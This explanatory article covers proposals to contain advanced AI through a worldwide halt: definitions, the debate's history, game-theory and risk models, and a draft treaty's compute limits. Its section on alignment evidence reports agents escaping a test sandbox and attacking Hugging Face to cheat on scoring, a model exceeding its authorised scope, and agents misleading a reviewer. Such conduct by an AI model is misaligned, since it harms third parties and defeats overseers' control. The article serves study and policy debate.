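# Containing advanced AI when alignment is doubted: what it would require, what history shows and what stands in the way

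## What containment means and where the proposal came from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), containment means preventing or delaying the development of dangerous AI anywhere in the world. The measures described as containment range from career choices to airstrikes. Its advocates doubt that researchers will learn to make very capable AI systems safe before companies build them, so they think nobody should build such systems until researchers know how. Writers on the internet forum LessWrong began arguing about the idea in earnest in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) gave its fullest statement in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s.

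### The terms

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests. The assistant is misaligned in this small respect, because the programmer wanted the program fixed. The programmer can catch this by reading the code, but alignment is difficult mostly because people overseeing a system that outperforms them may have no such check.

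Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but it would outdo the best engineers at designing chips and the best lawyers at drafting contracts. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is far from superintelligent because it can only play chess.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In March 2023 that meant OpenAI's GPT-4. A rule written for "frontier" models therefore covers different systems each year.

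Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. It comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days of continuous use. A government can therefore set a limit on training as a number of FLOP.

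### What containment is not

Containment aims to prevent dangerous AI systems from being created. It is easily confused with confinement, also called boxing, which restricts what an existing system can reach or do, for instance by running it on a machine with no internet connection.

A pause is a temporary stop with a date or a condition for resuming, and one company or state can adopt it alone. A halt is an enforced, open-ended stop to frontier AI development in all countries. Containment is an aim, and a halt is the most complete means of achieving it that anyone has proposed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a wider term, "capability restraint", and separates what one actor can do alone from what several must do together. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper.) Without anyone's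 consent, an actor that is ahead can "burn a lead", slowing down until rivals catch up, or drop out of the race and accept falling behind, but neither step stops anyone else.

Ordinary safety regulation sets conditions that a company must meet to proceed. Carlsmith would like AI companies to make safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe, at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies them. Such a law rests on the assumption that somebody can eventually meet the standard. If nobody can, the law halts development in the country that passed it, and differs from containment only in that it doesn't apply in other countries.

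Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a company finishes training a model, finds something alarming in its own tests and delays the release. This delay is a form of confinement because it limits access to a finished system. Staff can still use the model, and its successor may already be in training. Postponing the training run instead would have counted as a pause, but only for as long as the company kept its lead over less careful rivals.

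Export controls that deny advanced chips to a rival slow the rival's AI development, but whether they serve containment depends on what the state imposing them does at home. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing China, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing a coalition of democracies that secures its supply chain to gain "a clear advantage" in powerful AI. That coalition would withhold chips from others while it kept training. Under a worldwide halt, inspectors might enforce the same chip rules, but the state denying the chips would have stopped training too.

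A treaty that caps the size of new training runs and leaves existing models in use is containment, and if it binds every country with no end date, it is also a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, that a ban on advanced AI research need not take away today's chatbots. A fixed cap would eventually only delay dangerous AI, because better training methods yield the same capability from less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If methods become twice as efficient, a run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP produces what 2 × 10^25 FLOP produced before. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, wanted the cap to be lowered over the years.

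### What makes a strategy pessimistic

A pessimistic strategy here means one that assumes alignment research will probably not succeed in time, and so does not depend on it. Yudkowsky reckoned in 2023 that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of that year, and that making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long. He also expected no second attempt, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. A person can accept that alignment research will probably be too late and still believe that the problem has a solution. According to a reader's comment under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which cites one of its footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, but should pursue human cognitive enhancement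 instead.

Carlsmith is not a pessimist in this sense. He wants restraint because safety work takes time, including safety work that AI systems may do themselves, and he rejects the advice to give up on technical research. A slowdown on his terms could be fairly short if the research went well. The pessimist has to plan for a stop that holds even if the research goes nowhere for decades, which asks a good deal more of governments. (The pessimism covers alignment only. Anyone who proposes a worldwide halt is being rather hopeful about politics.)

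### From despair to a proposed ban

Yudkowsky was not hopeful about politics in 2022. On 1 April he announced on LessWrong, in a post that was only nominally an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, summarises his argument: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and no one has a plan that could plausibly work, and the right course is to maximise the log odds of survival. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of survival and the chance of extinction. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is worth about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 per cent, so effort is still worthwhile when survival is very unlikely. Yudkowsky saw little use in voluntary restraint. If the more careful companies backed off,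 he expected a less careful one to destroy the world perhaps a year later. The reply accepted the goal for the sake of argument but objected that the framing was demotivating.

Others were similarly pessimistic but drew a more practical conclusion. The same year, a LessWrong author writing as lc proposed a containment strategy based on persuading AI researchers to stop their work, and remarked that people seldom discussed such strategies. In December, Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, agreed that there had been something like a taboo on the subject and set out to break it.

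Grace complained of a double standard. People who feared extinction from AI had spent a decade and a half on the absurdly ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, and many gave up when it went badly. Yet they dismissed the plainer option of getting people not to build the dangerous machine as unrealistic, often within a sentence. Grace did not claim to know that slowing AI was wise, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved real thought before anyone rejected it. She used "slowing" broadly to include less AI progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, or a stop to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. Only the last comes close to containment as defined above, and only if it happens everywhere.

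One reason for the dismissal was a belief that technology cannot be held back. Grace answered with a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning. In her most striking case, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list shows that economic value alone does not ensure that a technology is developed on schedule. It is weaker support for containment, because most of the items needed only local restraint. France banned fracking while the United States went ahead with it, and a single exception of that kind would defeat a worldwide halt. Human cloning is a closer precedent, because countries with quite different cultures converged on leaving it alone, and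 Grace points out that they did so without explicit coordination.

Her more original argument addresses the usual objection that if one country slows down, a less scrupulous one will win the arms race. Grace modelled the race as a game between two players who each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. She then added a chance that if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

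| Who builds | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| This player alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| The other player alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no chance of destruction, building is always the better choice, and this is the true arms race. With certain destruction, building is never the better choice. At 50 per cent, each player does best to copy the other, building against a builder (−6 beats −10) and holding back if the other holds back (0 beats −1). The same payoffs give two thresholds for a general probability of destruction, *p*. Building against a player who holds back is better only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 45 per cent. Building against a builder is better if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which is true up to 90 per cent. Between those thresholds, mutual restraint is stable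 once both sides have reached it.

Grace says she invented the numbers, and losing the whole human future is surely worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. A larger loss would lower the 45 per cent threshold but leave the other at 90 per cent, because a player who faces a builder runs the same risk of destruction whether or not that player builds too. She also offers a fuller model in which unaligned AI carries only a 7 per cent chance of doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of that safety work carries over to the rival. She doubts that these models are very good either. They show only that "the other side will race" does not settle whether to race, and that anyone who makes this argument should also estimate the danger. Carlsmith, who builds on her analysis, adds a serious qualification. A government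 or company that does not believe in the danger will rush ahead whatever the others do, and would not even want an agreement under which everyone slowed down. On that view, the players' beliefs matter more than the payoffs.

The subject reached the newspapers in March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, when an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky replied in TIME on the day the letter came out. He said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also called for tracking every GPU sold and for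 a readiness to use force against data centres outside the agreement.

Yudkowsky had despaired the year before, and the article partly explains why his position changed. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing that AI might cause human extinction, tended to answer that perhaps nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He had thought it futile to try to persuade the companies, but he began to think everyone else could be persuaded, and by 2024 MIRI expected to put policy and communications ahead of its own research.

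The book, published in September 2025, put that choice into practice. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will develop goals of their own that conflict with human ones, and that humans would lose the conflict. Their online *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development, which they consider the only real path. They tell would-be protesters in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that they do not think a ban in one country alone is useful. They are more tentative about enforcement, and offer their measures in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* as first-draft ideas. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* places the pair in a dispute among people who all worry about AI. Incrementalists think a moderate tone preserves access to industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and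 might respond to a blunt case. Alexander notes that each camp sincerely believes its own position and also thinks it makes for better publicity.

In late 2026 a handful of companies build frontier AI. Most are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), while DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are some way behind. The models these firms sell have long surpassed GPT-4, the limit that the 2023 signatories proposed, but alignment methods have not kept up. Israel Hayom (2026), citing a September report in the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both researching how to keep superintelligent systems aligned and that neither had a dependable method. Both companies still expect to manage the risks well enough for people to enjoy the benefits. Several prominent firms and individuals have called for arrangements that would let laboratories and governments coordinate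 a slowdown, to give alignment research more time. This plan depends on the research succeeding, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not count on.

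## The argument from doubt about alignment to containment

Someone who doubts that alignment research will succeed in time still has some way to go before concluding that the world should halt AI development. The full argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Researchers will probably not solve alignment before somebody can build it.
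3. A halt can delay that day.
4. The delay would lower the total risk.

Most of the public debate is about how dangerous AI is and whether alignment will be ready in time. But someone who is very pessimistic about both can still reject a halt because they think it would collapse or that nobody would use the extra years well.

### Why present methods might end in catastrophe

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, summarise the case for danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that produce it. Researchers can sometimes find a feature of the weights that corresponds to a certain kind of input, but they cannot say with any certainty why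 a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. So nobody can write a goal directly into a model. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. If a far more capable system ended up with goals that did not include human survival, Scher and colleagues think it would plausibly cause extinction, either deliberately (for example, to stop humans from building a rival AI) or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

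This argument has a gap, because an AI's goals might not be lethal even if engineers cannot choose them. Yudkowsky and Soares try to close it. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they hold that the goals developers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that nothing stops AI from improving past the human level.

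Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks danger from advanced AI is likely by default but not assured. He calls the possibility of avoiding it "success without dignity", in answer to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity". He suggests that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may learn humanlike concepts, including doing what a supervisor hopes for. A fairly small amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they like, might then be enough to make the model aim to do that. Deceiving the supervisor would also earn reward, but a system of roughly human ability might struggle to keep up the deception under even a basic audit. Karnofsky adds that current methods are not clearly set up to produce systems that maximise some ambitious goal.

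Part of this reply is now out of date. Karnofsky was describing models that had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, and he guessed that later training would reward the results of long tasks more heavily, which leaves more room to reward deception by mistake. Developers have since moved in that direction. He also claims only a "nontrivial" chance, meaning something like more than 10 per cent, of avoiding an AI takeover even if the effort devoted to safety hardly grows. This is a good answer to anyone who is certain of doom, but someone could accept his estimate and still think that catastrophe is probable.

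Another objection is that the behaviour of present systems cannot establish the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a system's capability to do harm from its propensity to do it, and places the greatest uncertainty in the last step, from severe disruption to an outcome that humanity can never reverse. Nobody can test that step by experiment, so the behaviour of present systems cannot rule the danger out either.

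### The probabilities people give

There is no experiment to consult, so people have asked experts to guess. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. (Katja Grace also wrote the 2022 essay on slowing AI.) One group of 1,321 respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

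A second group was asked a narrower question, about such an outcome arising from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question. The two answers are inconsistent, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster and cannot be likelier than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the mismatch shows how unreliable the numbers are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also cites a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave figures nearly a million times apart depending on the form of the question, with much lower figures after they saw the odds of other rare events.

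The survey team asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on that round, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a tenth of the invited researchers replied, down from 15 per cent the year before. The survey probably under-represents people at the frontier companies, because they now publish less at the venues used to select researchers.

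Individuals gave their figures in interviews and posts. Scher and colleagues quote figures from Amodei and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. International Business Times reported the figure that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave on the BBC, and L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) includes an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave his in a series of video interviews that Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus.

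| Who | Figure | Of what | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Survey, 1,321 answers |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | The same | Survey, 10% response rate |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | About 3% | AI's share of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Average of forecasts |
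| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | Interview |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation | Podcast |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI killing all humans within a decade | Television interview |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Human extinction from AI within a decade | Post on X |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | Video interview |
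| Yudkowsky, 2025 | No percentage | Everyone dying, *if* anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Argument in a book |

These people are estimating different things. Amodei's wording would cover a war or an engineered plague that humanity survived, while Hinton and Hubinger mean everybody dead within ten years. Yudkowsky's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence using present methods, while most of the others account for the chance that nobody does. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent, and the chance that anyone builds such a system at 50 per cent, is putting the risk at 20 per cent if one is built.

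Who is asked matters as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard survey in which people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered nearly the same question as in the 2023 survey. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers'. The interviews that included Irving's also used an unrepresentative sample, as the interviewers admit.

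There is a real disagreement underneath, all the same. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, at effectively zero. The same survey suggests that many specialists in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they cannot. The 2023 answers fit this picture. Researchers rated eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and the only one whose median fell below an even chance was taking actions to attain power. The case for catastrophe leans heavily on that trait, so a researcher who doubts it will naturally give a low number. (Exposure to the arguments does not settle who is right,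 because people who already worry are likelier to read them.)

Most of these figures put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. Yudkowsky clearly thinks catastrophe is probable, and Irving compares it to a coin toss, but most of the others give figures between 3 and 25 per cent. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker premise, that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry, among others, takes stringent measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This premise is easier to defend than the claim that catastrophe is probable, but it makes the argument depend more on the claim that a halt would reduce the risk.

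### Whether alignment will come first

Irving has worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that the companies' plans all combine the same three methods. Developers train a model to have a good character, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems (which researchers call scalable oversight), and monitor the result closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this combination could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will.

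He worries that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human ability in important respects. He expects a sharp change once models outperform their supervisors, and he doubts that good behaviour will carry over. Around 2022 his team at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but wrote racist poems. The team could correct Sparrow and try again, as developers do whenever an experiment yields a weak model, but a serious enough alignment failure might not allow a second attempt.

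How well oversight works depends on whether AI systems can police one another. Irving compares an untrustworthy AI to Lyndon Johnson, who as US Senate majority leader waited to call a vote until enough opponents had left the chamber. Nobody of equal skill was there to point out the trick. Irving thinks a well-designed system that includes an equally skilled opponent could remove much of the danger. Karnofsky similarly hopes for AI "watchdogs" that would make it hard for other systems to act together against people.

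In July 2026 a large number of AI systems did act together. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two safety organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, Smartmania reports. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The OpenAI researchers in charge did not know it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

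The breach is good evidence that developers cannot yet make capable agents respect limits, and that agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend. It is also some evidence against the hope that AI systems will check one another, though nobody had trained these agents to monitor other systems. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking exercise, so they may behave differently in ordinary work, and they were trying to get a good score, which is very different from seeking to rule the world. Hubinger also distinguishes present systems from later ones. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as calling the risk from present models "low" in the same statement that put the risk over the next decade above 10 per cent.

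A second setback followed in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Two months after the breach, the company had a new model with a closely related fault, but OpenAI found the fault in testing and gave up the release, which is how the companies' plans are supposed to work. Testing is harder to rely on for superintelligence, because a test can only catch what a model does during the test, and a system more capable than its testers might behave well until they had finished.

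The best evidence for confidence had come in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, sent the model to a separate evaluator and used the score to guide its next attempt.

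On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result the method had covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which made it hard to do well by improving one and neglecting the rest. A method that covered 60 per cent of the distance on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score 33 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 43. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved would score zero.

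For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains survived on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had offered ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. (The humans could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.)

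Another experiment comes closer to supporting optimism about alignment. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Using some 2,400 training examples, it brought that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. If each generation of AI could align a slightly more capable one, alignment might keep pace with capability. However, these two models were very close in ability, and human overseers could still judge the results.

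Chen and colleagues claim only to have mitigated the failures, not solved them. In their comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the target models were tiny compared with frontier models. Cheating occurred in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, including eight in which an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans, but none of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

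The larger limitation is that every failure in the study could be measured against a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the decisive questions in alignment have no benchmark. Developers cannot safely put a superintelligence in a position to do great harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People judge such questions badly, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers overlook. A safety assessment could therefore look convincing and be wrong even if no AI system had tried to sabotage it.

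Errors can also arise in combining the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if they share a blind spot, all three may miss it one time in ten, and an assessment that assumed independence would understate the danger a hundredfold. Agents with the same weights and training data are fairly likely to share blind spots. Later experiments expose such mistakes in physics, but with superintelligence the mistake might be discovered only through a catastrophe.

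Bowkis and colleagues have not shown that automated research must fail. They name two possible remedies, better oversight and training on easier tasks whose lessons carry over to harder ones, but consider both unsolved. The year's evidence on the whole supports doubt, because researchers have made quick progress on faults they can measure but have no results from a system that outperforms its overseers.

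How much to doubt alignment depends heavily on how much time is left. Irving expects superintelligence in two or three years but allows that it could take ten or twenty. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But Portfolio notes that researchers gave 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated. If the later dates are right, alignment research has decades left and halting now is much less urgent.

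### What a halt would have to achieve

A halt delays superintelligence only if it covers everyone who could build it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. The delay premise therefore holds only if both powers agree to halt, can detect secret projects anywhere, and limit research that would make small training runs as dangerous as large ones.

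For the delay to lower total risk, safety research has to improve while the halt lasts, and a halt that fails must not leave the world much worse off. It might well do so, by releasing an overhang of unused chips and methods or by leaving the least careful developer in front. (The benefits lost and the power concentrated in the enforcers' hands also count against a halt.)

A small model with invented inputs shows how these conditions interact. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence now. Safety research lowers this risk by 5 per cent a year in relative terms, so after *t* years of halt the risk is *p* × 0.95^*t*. The halt is meant to last ten years and has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. If it fails, companies build superintelligence at the end of that year, and disorder from the failure adds 10 percentage points to the risk.

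The halt lasts the full ten years with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, and the risk has by then fallen to about 0.60*p*. It fails in year *t* with probability 0.05 × 0.95^(*t*−1), and the risk is then *p* × 0.95^*t* + 0.10. Weighting each outcome by its probability and adding them up gives

risk with a halt ≈ 0.67*p* + 0.04

| Risk without a halt | With a halt, safety improving 5% a year | With a halt, no safety progress |
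|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 25% | 21% | 29% |
| 50% | 38% | 54% |

A halt breaks even at a starting risk of about 12 per cent, so someone who starts at 50 per cent should want it and someone who starts at 5 per cent should not. The December 2024 survey does not settle whether this halt is worthwhile, because its median of 10 per cent is below the break-even point and its mean of 18 per cent is above it. A 10 per cent chance of extinction may be unacceptable, but the model shows that this alone does not justify a halt, because a halt could raise the chance, say to 11 per cent.

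The break-even point depends heavily on the other inputs. It rises to about 27 per cent if safety research lowers the risk by only 2 per cent a year, and to about 24 per cent if the yearly chance of failure doubles to 10 per cent. Doubling the penalty for failure has almost exactly the same effect as doubling the chance of it. If a failed halt does no extra damage, any safety progress makes the halt worthwhile.

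If safety research makes no progress, the halt adds 4 points of risk whatever the initial risk, so there is no break-even point. This weakens the case for a halt made by the most pessimistic advocates, who expect the least from alignment research. The arguments of Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem, since extra years are worth less if people will go on misjudging alignment research however long they study it. A pessimist can still defend a halt in two ways. One is to propose that it last until safety comes from somewhere else, such as the human cognitive enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, but it would then have to hold for far longer than ten years. The other is to value the years of delay for their own sake, which the model does not do. The model may also overstate the benefit of a halt, because it compares halting with building superintelligence at once. If superintelligence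 is twenty years off anyway, much of the safety research would happen without a halt.

Most of the public argument is about the size of the danger, but that settles whether to halt only for people whose estimates are very high or very low. Many published estimates fall between roughly 10 and 50 per cent. In that range, two people can agree on the danger and still disagree about halting, because one of them thinks the halt would hold or expects more from a decade of safety research. Researchers seem to be divided in this way. In the December 2024 survey, 51 per cent of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, but only 34 per cent said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and the same share preferred faster progress.

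## What a verified worldwide halt would require

The success of a halt would depend first on whether participating countries could catch one another cheating. The most detailed plan for this is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and a long commentary in which they look for precedents, mostly in arms control. They think it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, though advances in AI could make it inadequate later. The plan relies on a physical bottleneck. Anyone can copy software in seconds, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive, difficult to make and hard to hide in large numbers.

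### Why every country has to take part

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that a partial halt would gain about six months if the United States stopped alone, and a couple of years if China stopped too. They base these figures on how far the next-best developers trailed in 2025, so each figure is the time a follower would need to reach the point where the leader stopped. Nobody knows how far superintelligence lies beyond that point, but the distance doesn't affect the delay. If a Chinese company caught up after six months and then continued at the old pace, superintelligence would arrive about six months late. A follower with nobody left to copy might progress more slowly, in which case both figures are too low. Both delays are far shorter than the decades the agreement is meant to allow for.

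To encourage other countries to join, the coalition would let members buy and run AI chips under supervision and would by default refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Holdouts that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

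### The limits on training

The rules for a training run would depend on how many computing operations (FLOP) it used. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do a smaller run without approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training a model gets after its first large run. This limit would cover every model that already exists when the agreement begins. Companies have released many of these models for anyone to download, and no government can recall them, but post-training them beyond the limit would be illegal.

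Companies already train far above these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model it gives away. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 had exceeded 10^25, starting with GPT-4. The agreement would ban new training runs of GPT-4's size, but everyone could keep using the models already trained at that scale.

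A company that wanted to train a model in the middle band would first show the coalition's technical staff its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. They could also exempt projects such as self-driving cars or medical systems, even above 10^24 FLOP.

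Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead. They set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and to allow for algorithmic progress.

### How many chips it takes to break the limits

Inspectors can enforce a FLOP limit only if they know how many chips could break it. The draft's unit of computing capacity is the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs just under 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Training runs typically achieve about half of that, or 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so

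seconds needed = FLOP / (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. A violator would need about 260 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The table gives the times for other cluster sizes and the deadline for authorities to register every cluster of each size.

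| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 260 | 21 hours | 90 days | Day 100 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues estimate times half as long because they assume a cheater would use an 8-bit format, in which the same chips run about twice as fast. By their estimate, about 130 chips would be enough for a 90-day run. Under either assumption, inspectors must be able to find hidden clusters of a few hundred chips.

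The deadlines follow from the same arithmetic. In the 8-bit format, 1,000 chips need about 12 days for a banned run and 100 chips need about 117, so each deadline comes shortly before the smallest clusters it covers could finish. Larger clusters with the same deadline could finish well before it. A site with 900 chips would need 13 to 26 days, depending on the format, and authorities might not register it until day 100. This gap is tolerable if a single run at 10^24 FLOP is harmless, which is what the authors expect with current methods. (The timetable, from an appendix, is also looser than the agreement itself, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.)

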